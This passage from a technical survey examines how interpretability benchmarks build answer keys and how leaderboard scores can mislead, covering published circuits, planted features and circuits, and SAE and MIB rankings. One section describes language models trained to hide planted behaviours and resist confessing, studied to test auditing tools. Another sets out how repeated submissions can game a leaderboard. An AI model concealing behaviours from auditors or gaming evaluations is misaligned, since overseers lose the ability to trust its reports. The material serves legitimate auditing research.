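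The paper also reports a deletion test, which doesn't depend on the motif key. For SP1 and TBP, hiding the top-ranked positions hardly lowered the model's confidence, whichever method ranked them. The paper takes this as a sign that no method found the features that mattered. However, a model that relied on composition would give the same result, because its evidence would be spread over the whole sequence and hiding a few dozen bases would remove little of it.

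A reviewer could tell these possibilities apart by shuffling the bases within each motif, which keeps the composition but destroys the pattern. If the model's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the model uses the motif and the key applies to that sequence. If it stays at 0.9, the key describes the biology but not what the model uses.

Agreement between the five methods can't replace the answer key. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.37. The best pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494 on their 20 most important positions, which the paper describes as agreement on fewer than half of them. But Jaccard similarity divides the shared positions by all the positions that either method chose, so about 13 of each method's 20 were shared. This is more agreement than the paper suggests, but it doesn't show that the shared positions are correct.

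Known biology also makes it easy to pick examples that look good. The paper used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that applied interpretability methods. Of these, 86% used only one method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, most reported one to three successes, and only 2.8% tested an interpretation in the laboratory. Even in the paper's own experiments, where the methods often missed, it was easy to find a sequence on which LIME's peak lined up with the motif.

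### Published circuits as a key

The obvious answer key for a circuit is what earlier researchers concluded about it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to explain circuits and compared its explanations with six published analyses.

The agent receives a list of a circuit's components and has to say what each one does. Most components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, can look at which tokens a head attends to, use the logit lens and patch activations. After each round of results, it proposes several hypotheses and designs new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. In a simpler *one-shot* system, the same model describes each component straight away from a fixed set of results. In both systems, Claude then groups the components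 by function.

GPT-5 acts as the judge and matches each description to one of the published ones for that circuit. The table lists the six tasks.

| Task | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than (a war's end year must follow its start) | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
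| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking (which object is in which box) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent and the one-shot system both did fairly well, with similar scores, but neither consistently matched the experts. Haklay and colleagues think the comparison undervalues the agent, because the judge scores only the final descriptions. For example, the agent tested one IOI head on sentences about companies as well as people, and concluded that the head worked only for human names. The published label, "name mover", doesn't make this distinction, so the score can't reflect whether the agent's extra claim is right.

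The published groups also make some high scores easy to get. In the greater-than task, one group consists of all the MLPs and the other of all the heads, so an explainer could pick the right group just by knowing whether a component is an MLP or a head. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 entries are "value fetcher heads", which retrieve the object from the correct box. An explainer that described every head this way would match the key about 62% of the time. A benchmark like this should report that score next to the agent's.

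### Published labels that only partly fit

Some disagreements between the agent and the key were probably not the agent's fault. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

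That is far more often than chance in a long text, so the label has some basis. Also, the original analysis was of IOI sentences, where the head may behave more regularly. But the explanation "attends to the previous token in some contexts" would be more accurate than the key, and the judge might still count it as a miss.

They then checked the 40 value fetchers on 500 examples each. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%. For another, the logit lens gave an incorrect object as the top prediction in 66% of cases. A third test supported the label, but only weakly. If a head helps to retrieve the right object, replacing its activation with one from a different prompt should seldom make that object more likely. For every head, the replacement raised the object's probability by a percentage point or more in at most 18% of cases,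 but a head that does nothing would also pass this test.

### A model that already knows the answer

The answer key for a famous circuit is in the scientific literature, which language models train on. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it experiments or web access. From memory, it correctly listed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups, and its only errors in those groups were two extra heads. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized part of the circuit.

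A reviewer who looked for suspicious wording or a suspiciously high score would probably have missed this. During the analysis, Claude never said that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and its score wasn't perfect.

A model can also do well by guessing. Claude said it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit, then outlined how such a circuit would have to work: link each object to its box, store the link, find the box in the question and retrieve the object. This broadly matched the published analysis. Only a few kinds of circuit have been studied in detail, so a model that knows the field has few possibilities to choose from.

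### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out how far the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results on the IOI task. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

The systems receive the true results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. Accuracy changed little up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and fell clearly above that. If the systems were reciting the circuit from memory, noise should hardly affect their accuracy.

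The fall is good evidence that the systems use the experimental results. The flat part is much harder to interpret, because the true signal is still easy to see at a mixing level of 0.7. Suppose the logit lens gives the name "Mary" a probability of 0.9. Shuffling moves the 0.9 to an arbitrary token, such as "lamp". In the mixture, "lamp" gets about 0.63 and "Mary" about 0.27. If each prompt gets its own shuffle, the large false values land on unrelated tokens, while the second-largest value is consistently on a sensible name. An attentive reader could work out what the head does, and so could a system with no memory of the circuit. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the flat part could reflect either memory or recovery of the original pattern.

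The fall at high noise doesn't rule out memory either. A system that remembers the circuit might still write a description that fits the shuffled results, because it is instructed to rely on experiments. When the results are true, its memory matches them and could help it choose the published interpretation over an equally good one.

A sharper test would be to swap labels, presenting all the results for head 9.9, a name mover, as results for head 5.5, which belongs to a different group, and vice versa. A system that uses the evidence would describe the head labelled 5.5 as a name mover, while one that relies on remembered head numbers would give it the role published for 5.5. The test wouldn't detect a system that recognises the task from its prompts and remembers the list of roles but not the head numbers.

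### Swapping heads instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published key. If two heads do the same job, the model should behave much the same after they trade places. For each pair of heads, the procedure is:

1. Swap the weights that determine where each head attends (the KQ circuit) and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change.
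2. Restore them, swap the weights that determine what each head copies (the OV circuit), and measure again.
3. Average the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

The change is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The distances then show how well a proposed grouping fits. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

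$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.14$ scores about 0.29. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score for each grouping, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
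| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which supports both the measure and the published groupings. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the experts. The exception was IOI in Pythia-160M, the circuit with the doubtful previous-token head, where the rank correlation was only 0.03. But even the experts' best score of 0.21 is low, and on coloured objects their groups did no better than those of the automatic systems.

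Random grouping is also an easy baseline to beat. The systems grouped heads separately at each token position, and heads that work at different positions are likely to do different jobs. A harder baseline would shuffle heads only within a position. Two heads with almost no effect on the output will also seem interchangeable under this measure, whatever they do. And because the measure scores only the grouping, a system could group the right heads together and call the name movers "punctuation heads" without lowering its score. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

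### Planting the relevant feature in the data

Builders can avoid relying on earlier conclusions by creating the mechanism themselves. One way is to alter the training data so that only one feature predicts the label, but ruling out other features is hard. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. Its builders had argued that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. But a model trained on this dataset could classify the animals accurately without the background, so nobody could be sure which features it used.

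Their own procedure first makes the existing features unreliable. With photographs of two similar bird species, it works as follows:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and otherwise flip it. A model that looks only at the bird can now be right at most $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time, on average.
2. Change the image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image in the positive class.
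3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new images.

With $r = 0.5$, the bird does not help the model classify the image. If a model is right on 190 of 200 test images, it must be using the watermark, because the probability of doing that well by guessing is below $10^{-40}$. Attributions should then fall almost entirely on the region where the watermark can appear, even in images without one, because the model can use the watermark's absence as evidence for the other class.

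Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods with watermarks, blurring and three other image changes. None consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution there when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there, so SHAP achieved about half of the possible improvement over random. The methods were generally better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence.

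The results for text were more extreme. In one dataset, positive beer reviews used only "the" as an article and negative ones only "a". The classifiers were more than 97% accurate, so they must have relied on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Averaged over 11 training runs, articles received only 10.3% of the classifiers' total attention weight, which many researchers had read as an explanation. *Rationale models*, which select a few words and classify the text from those alone, selected articles almost perfectly. But when only half of each review had meaningful articles, they often selected meaningless ones from the other half too.

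The procedure's guarantee is about the model's accuracy, but attribution methods usually explain its confidence. A bird's plumage could move a model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 without changing any of its answers, and an attribution method would be right to give the plumage some credit. So a score slightly below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the method is wrong. This can hardly explain the result for attention weights, which was close to what an even spread over all words would give. Anyone building an image benchmark should also run an edge detector as a baseline.

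### Circuits written in code or trained to order

A planted feature shows what a model must use but not how the model processes it. Benchmark builders can get an answer key for the internal mechanism by writing the mechanism first. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so each component's role is known from the program. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 such programs and their compiled models in *TracrBench*. They hoped language models could write the programs, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, so people had to write the rest.

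Compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that compiled models never store several features in overlapping directions, which trained models are thought to do. A method tuned on compiled models could learn to look for nonzero values. *Tracr* acknowledges that people are unlikely ever to compile a full language model this way.

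Gupta and colleagues therefore train ordinary transformers to implement a known circuit. They build on interchange intervention training, an existing technique in which the builder assigns each step of the circuit to a part of the transformer. During training, they replace a step's value with its value from another input, make the same replacement in the assigned part, and penalise any difference between the circuit's output and the transformer's.

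This leaves a loophole, because the training never replaces the values of the other parts. Suppose the circuit should compute $3x+2$. The assigned part $A$ computes this, two other parts compute $B = x$ and $C = -x$, and the model outputs $A+B+C$. On an input of 1, the output is $5+1-1=5$. Replacing $A$ with its value for an input of 4 gives $14+1-1=14$, which is also correct, so the model passes. But replacing $B$ with its value for an input of 4 gives $5+4-1=8$ instead of 5. The builder's key lists no role for $B$, so an explainer that correctly reported its effect would lose marks.

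*Strict* interchange intervention training closes the loophole by also replacing the parts outside the key and penalising any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until they passed every test of both kinds of replacement on held-out inputs. Some parts outside the key had large effects under the older technique, but such parts had little effect under the strict version.

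InterpBench contains 86 of these models. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods for finding circuits, and found a statistically significant difference between two methods that had performed similarly in an earlier comparison ($p \approx 0.0004$). They also tested how realistic their models were by applying one circuit-finding method to them, to compiled models and to ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks. When they removed the parts that the method rejected, the accuracy of their models tracked that of the ordinary transformers more closely than the accuracy of the compiled models did.

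The key still has limits. Parts outside the circuit may add a constant to the output, so an explainer that uses zero ablation could find an effect where, according to the key, there is none. The models are also small, and each performs only one task. The IOI model has six layers and implements a simplified version of the published circuit, so success on it doesn't show that a method would find the circuit in GPT-2.

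### Planted behaviours that are too easy to find

Model organisms make planted answer keys possible in larger language models, although a model can follow a planted rule, such as one of Pando's, without computing it the way the builder wrote it. A bigger worry is that planting a behaviour leaves traces in the model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They then turned this difference into words with Patchscopes, or added it to the organism's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding the difference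 made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

An agent with these activation results and five prompts identified at least the broad topic of the training for 91% of the organisms, and with no prompts it still reached 82%. An agent without the results reached 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying details was harder. The first agent got one of the top two grades for 30% of the organisms, and the second got one for 1%.

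This method detects that all the training examples shared a topic, so on a benchmark made of such organisms it would look like a powerful way to find hidden behaviours. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When they removed it, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace, so the method might find nothing in a model whose bad behaviour arose from such training.

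Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the planted facts weakened it a lot, and when the amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably name the topic. Mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one small Llama model, so a builder has to check that the behaviour remains.

AuditBench shows how much the training method can affect an investigator's success. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the 14 behaviours with either documents or demonstrations, and also trained the models not to confess. One method gave the models examples of good evasions, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. On average across all tools, the investigator found the behaviour 51.3% of the time in models trained on documents and evasions, and 22.2% of the time in models trained on demonstrations with KTO.

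The value of the tools also varied by model type. On the easiest type, giving the investigator a white-box tool raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On both types trained with KTO, it lowered success by more than three percentage points. Whether looking inside the model appears to help or hurt therefore depends on which types a benchmark includes. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models that had all learned from evasions without KTO.

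AuditBench's scoring raises two further problems with the key. The first is that the investigator may submit ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and deferring to users, are well-known faults of language models. If a fixed list of ten common faults matched five of the 14 behaviours, submitting it without contacting a model would succeed about 36% of the time, close to the 35.5% that the investigator achieved with ordinary chat. Nobody has reported that baseline, though it would take little computation. The second problem is that the original model had quirks that the builders didn't remove, so an investigator can find a real fault and get no credit.

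### Testing a key before relying on it

The first test measures how much of the key an explainer can produce without evidence. The evaluator gives the explainer the name of the task and one example, withholds all tools, and scores its descriptions in the usual way. If an explainer scores 0.70 with experiments and 0.55 without, the experiments account for at most 0.15 of its score. The evaluator should word the prompt in several ways and run the same test on the judge. Planted circuits reduce the threat of recall. InterpBench, for example, assigns its circuits to randomly chosen heads. But its keys are public, so future models could learn them.

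The evaluator should then check the key by intervention. For each entry, the evaluator writes down what should happen if the entry is right, then tests that prediction on inputs the original researchers didn't use. An entry such as "previous-token head" can become "attends most to the previous token in 42% of ordinary texts", which lets the judge give credit for a qualified description. The check should include parts the key leaves out, as strict training does. For planted behaviours, the evaluator should also test whether an explainer can name the behaviour from activations on unrelated text. If it can, the explainer may be scoring well by detecting a trace of the training.

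Planting the same behaviour in several ways shows whether a result depends on the planting method. The builder should report results for each type of model separately, since averaging would make a tool that gains seven points on one type and loses three on another seem mildly useful. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types because nobody knows which type best resembles a future frontier model.

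### Imperfect keys as a lower bound

Defenders of imperfect keys can argue that a flawed key makes a good explainer look less accurate than it is. Suppose the explainer is right on a fraction $a$ of the items and the key on a fraction $k$, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The explainer then agrees with the key on a fraction $a \times k$ of the items. This can't exceed $a$, so the explainer's score is a lower bound on its accuracy. For example, an explainer that is right on 90% of the items would score 72% against a key that is right on 80%.

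The argument that a score is a lower bound fails if the explainer and the answer key share mistakes. If the published key is right 80% of the time, a model that has memorised it scores 100% while being right only 80% of the time, and it beats an explainer that is right 90% of the time. An attribution method designed to appeal to people has the same advantage when it is scored against human highlights. Evaluators therefore have to run the recall test and the check by intervention before they claim that a score is a lower bound.

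If a method can't find a planted watermark that accounts for nearly all of a model's accuracy, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler cues in a real dataset. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a "dry run" on a model with a known feature before applying a method to the model of interest. Passing the dry run doesn't show that the method will work on natural mechanisms, which may be harder to find.

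A method's failure can also be misleading, because an artificial model can lack what the method was designed for. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders (SAEs) out of their comparison because models that perform a single task have so few features that they don't store them in overlapping directions. An SAE that failed on such a model could still be useful on a large one.

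## Checking whether a leaderboard ranking reflects better explanations

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods by their benchmark scores. Even if the answer key is right and nothing leaks to the scorer, the top method may not explain models better than the ones below it. Its lead may come from luck, from tuning to the test items, or from changes that raise the metric without improving explanations. The last is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

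Scoring the winner again, on new items and on a different task, helps to tell these causes apart.

| Reason for the lead | New items, same metric | Useful task outside the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Lead disappears | No lead |
| Tuning to the test items | Lead disappears | No lead |
| Goodhart's law | Lead remains | No lead |
| Better explanations | Lead remains | Lead remains |

Luck and tuning look the same in this table, but the size of the drop that luck would cause can be calculated in advance.

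### How large a lead luck can produce

Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and the benchmark measures each one on its own sample of 400 items. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400} = 0.02$. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is too high by about

$$1.87 \times 0.02 \approx 0.037$$

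The winner therefore scores about 0.837 and leads the runner-up by an average of about 0.009, although no method is better than any other. On new items, the winner's score will tend to fall back to 0.80.

Leaderboards usually score every method on the same items, which makes the effect smaller. Hard items lower all the scores and leave the order unchanged. If the methods share half of the variance, the winner's lead over the average method shrinks to about 0.026.

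The standard error should account for everything that would change if someone repeated the whole evaluation, including the random seed used in training. A standard error calculated from the items alone can be much too small.

### What repeated submissions add

If each of the 20 teams submits ten equally good variants with independent errors, the winner has the best of 200 scores instead of 20, and its expected excess rises from 0.037 to about 0.055. A single team can also move up the leaderboard by submitting variants that are no better than its first. With a standard error of 0.02, its best score will be too high by an average of about 0.031 after ten variants and 0.050 after 100.

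A team can raise its score further by using the scores of its earlier submissions. Suppose a leaderboard tests yes-or-no predictions on 1,000 hidden items and reports the accuracy of every submission. A team submits 100 sets of random guesses, reverses every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 100. The vote gets about 60% on the hidden items and 50% on any others. The team can do this without seeing any items or answers, because it needs only the scores to decide which sets to reverse.

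Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that limits this feedback, which they called the Ladder. It works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a step size, such as 0.025.
2. When a submission arrives, they compare its score with the best score they have shown so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step, they show it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise they show the old best score again.

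If the best score shown is 0.500, only about 5% of random submissions will exceed 0.525 and give the team any information. Once the leaderboard shows 0.525, a submission has to exceed 0.550, which fewer than one random submission in 1,000 will do. So the team learns almost nothing from 100 random submissions. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions, even when teams adapt to the feedback.

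With the Ladder, the leaderboard can't show a real improvement smaller than the step. This is a serious drawback in a field that advances by gains of 0.01, though a benchmark with noise above 0.01 can't confirm such gains anyway. The Ladder also doesn't address Goodhart's law, because it limits overfitting to the test items but doesn't prevent methods from exploiting a poorly chosen metric.

### A metric that lost its connection with human ratings

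*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of Goodhart's law on a real explanation leaderboard, the one for HotpotQA. In HotpotQA, a system answers a question from ten Wikipedia articles and selects the sentences that support its answer, which serve as the explanation. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how much both the answer and the selected sentences overlap with an answer key.

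Schuff and colleagues took ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, and had 75 people rate their output, with five people assigned to each system. They then calculated the correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings for the systems submitted within each 12-month window. Over three years of submissions, the correlations fell from moderately positive to weak, and some became negative.

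This is what Goodhart's law predicts, but the evidence is weak. The study covers ten systems over three years, so a typical window contains only three or four, and a rank correlation among so few can change sign when two swap places. Later systems may also have been closer in quality, which lowers a correlation even if nobody has exploited the metric. Raters judged how helpful and consistent the explanations seemed. Schuff and colleagues deliberately set faithfulness aside, so the study can't show whether joint-F1 became a worse guide to what the systems computed.

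Another of their results doesn't depend on time. An artificial system that returned the answer key had a perfect joint-F1, but people rated seven of the ten real systems as more usable. With five raters per system, small differences between the ratings could be noise, but the system with the perfect score clearly didn't get the highest ratings.

They propose ranking systems on several scores without averaging them. A system belongs to the first *Pareto front* if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Removing that front and repeating the procedure gives the second front, and so on. A developer then can't reach the top by trading a large loss on one score for a gain in the average.

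A system is on the first Pareto front if no other system does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Adding scores makes this easier to achieve. When Schuff and colleagues ranked 15 systems this way on six human measures, eight shared first place, including one that gave random answers alongside the correct supporting sentences. They acknowledge that a developer can also reach the first front by optimising a single score.

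### How the winner changes within SAEBench

SAEBench already reports several scores. Karvonen and colleagues argue that its eight metrics can't sensibly be combined into one, because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise. Four have appeared in earlier sections: reconstruction, the detection score, sparse probing and causal editing, which SAEBench calls RAVEL. The other four are:

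- **Feature absorption.** This detects latents with arbitrary gaps. For example, a latent for words that start with S might miss 5% of them because other latents have taken those words over.
- **Unlearning.** The tester suppresses latents related to biology and checks whether the model loses its knowledge of biology but keeps the rest.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** The tester trains a classifier on biased data, such as professions mixed up with gender, then removes the latents for gender and measures how much the bias shrinks.
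- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** The tester removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The best type depends on the metric and on $L_0$, the average number of latents active at once. The table gives their results for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

| Metric | Range of $L_0$ | Best type |
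|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Below 100 | BatchTopK |
| Reconstruction | 100–500 | Most types about equal |
| Absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR, TPP | 40–200 | Matryoshka |
| Sparse probing with one latent | Above 200 | ReLU, the original design |

A Matryoshka SAE has nested sets of latents, each trained to reconstruct the activations by itself. This encourages the smallest set to learn general concepts.

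Scores also depend on the number of latents. As it rose from 4,000 to 65,000, detection scores and reconstruction generally improved for every type of SAE, but absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most types but generally rose for Matryoshka, so Matryoshka's lead on SCR depends partly on the dictionary size the tester chooses. Comparing two SAEs that differ in sparsity or size may therefore be a poor test of their designs. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each new type at several values of $L_0$ between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines.

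### Whether the metrics follow known features

When metrics disagree, the tester needs a case where the right answer is known to tell which one to believe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built one in *SynthSAEBench* by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features occur together, and others can be active only when a more general "parent" feature is active, just as "dog" would require "animal".

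They measure recovery by pairing each latent's direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_i$, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averaging the similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ is the number of true features. A perfect dictionary scores 1. Random directions would score up to about 0.15, because with so many features, each latent slightly resembles one of them by chance.

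Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true features. A leaderboard based on reconstruction would therefore have ranked Matryoshka SAEs below a design that recovered the features less well.

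Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, then used the same artificial model to test three of its other metrics on 35 SAEs. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC, for concepts the SAEs had enough latents to learn. It also gives the smallest score difference between two single runs that Chanin considers reliable, based on a separate test on a real SAE, and the number of datasets each metric normally uses.

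| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Smallest reliable difference | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.035 | 5 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.65 | 0.031 | 2 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | 0.086 | 2 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.039 | 2 |

Sparse probing scores track recovery fairly well, but they stop distinguishing between good SAEs before the SAEs are perfect. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

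SCR reverses direction when the tester removes many latents. Even with ten removed, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP had no correlation with MCC when the tester removed ten latents. The correlation was 0.60 with 500 removed, but that isn't reassuring because it was even higher (0.71) for features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn.

These results weaken SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five leading scores came from SCR and TPP. But Matryoshka SAEs also recovered features well on SynthSAEBench, which is separate evidence for the design. That evidence holds only if real models store features as directions, as the artificial model does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing the benchmark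 is weaker evidence that an SAE will work on a real model than failing is that it won't.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

A leaderboard entry is usually a single trained object, while readers want to know about the method that produced it. SAEs trained with the same method can differ a lot. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. The overlap of about 30% mentioned earlier is for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The older ReLU design was more stable across seeds than the newer TopK design, even at the same sparsity.

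This result alone doesn't show that rankings are unstable, because two SAEs with different features can have the same average score. But Chanin's audit shows that rankings of similar SAEs are unstable. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics, counting each setting of a test as a separate metric. Only seven metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the other 27 metrics, the top-scoring variant was different for each seed.

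Chance alone would give about the same result. If four variants are equally good, three seeds will produce three different winners in $\frac{4 \times 3 \times 2}{4^3} = 37.5\%$ of cases, or about ten of the 27 metrics without a clear signal. The metrics aren't independent, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that those nine metrics were detecting real differences.

Using more datasets helps a benchmark detect smaller differences. The sparse probing variant sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five, and its smallest reliable difference with one latent is 0.004 instead of 0.035. It was also one of the few metrics that could distinguish the Matryoshka variants.

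Adding more items to the same few tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks. Suppose one method's lead over another varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.04. On four tasks, the standard error of its average lead is $0.04/\sqrt{4} = 0.02$, whether each task has 1,000 items or a million.

### MIB and its hidden test items

*MIB* has two leaderboards, both scored on hidden test items. The circuit track ranks methods that find the components responsible for a task. The causal variable track ranks methods that find where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in addition. The sum 17 + 25 carries a 1, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If a method has located the carry correctly, copying the value at that location from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer to the first from 42 to 32.

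Teams develop their methods on public data and then upload a circuit or a set of features, which the organisers score on hidden data. For IOI, the task of choosing the right name, the hidden sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones. This protects against methods that have only adapted to particular names. But the multiple-choice task has only 50 hidden items, so a method with a true success rate of 98% would get all 50 right about 36% of the time.

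*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports the results of a competition on MIB with four teams and ten methods. The table shows some of the circuit results. The score is the circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the circuit's curve and the full model (see the first section), so lower is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
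| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Existing gradient method (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | Not entered |
| Filter for connections with consistent effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Scores for whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | Not entered |

All four methods beat a random circuit on GPT-2 by too wide a margin to be noise. The ranking among them could be noise, because their scores are within 0.01 of each other and the published table has no error bars. The differences between models are much larger. On the same task, the method that scores whole paths ties for first on GPT-2 but does badly on Qwen.

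MIB's other circuit metric, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve, and higher is better. On IOI in GPT-2, the method that averages four others had the highest CPR, at 2.43. This means its circuits preferred the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model did. A single set of circuits can't have both this CPR and a CMD of 0.03, because

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk \;\geq\; \left|\int_0^1 (f(k) - 1)\,dk\right| = |\text{CPR} - 1|$$

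where $f(k)$ is the score of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections. A CPR of 2.43 forces CMD to be at least 1.43. The method must have produced different circuits for the two metrics, and someone who wants a faithful copy of the model should ignore the ones that won on CPR.

In the causal variable track, a method can keep its lead on hidden items without giving a better explanation. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS, which learns a direction to patch. On questions about which country a city is in, accuracy on Llama rose from 58% to 70%. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that highly flexible methods of this kind can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. Testing on hidden items doesn't detect this problem, because a method that computes the variable itself will also do so on new items. The team's simpler version, which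 is less able to compute the variable itself, also reached 70%, which is mildly reassuring. A better check would be to run both versions on a model with random weights.

### Whether anyone has measured overfitting

The SAEBench and MIB papers, the report on the shared task and Chanin's audit don't measure overfitting to the items on these two leaderboards, so the claim that it happens is an inference. Chanin shows that some metrics are noisy and that some track the wrong thing, but both faults would exist even if nobody had ever tuned an SAE to those metrics.

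The risk is greater with SAEBench than with MIB. SAEBench's code is public and takes one to two hours per SAE, so a developer can run it many times and publish the best result without anyone else knowing how many attempts there were. MIB's hidden items make this harder, and with ten methods in the shared task, developers had had little opportunity to tune their methods to those items.

MIB's organisers could measure overfitting by publishing each entry's score on both the public and the hidden items. Suppose methods without tuning score 0.02 worse on the hidden items, because those are slightly harder, while heavily tuned methods score 0.06 worse. The extra 0.04 would be an estimate of how much the tuned methods had adapted to the public items. To make the same comparison for SAEBench, someone would first have to collect new datasets for the same metrics.

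### The case for leaderboards

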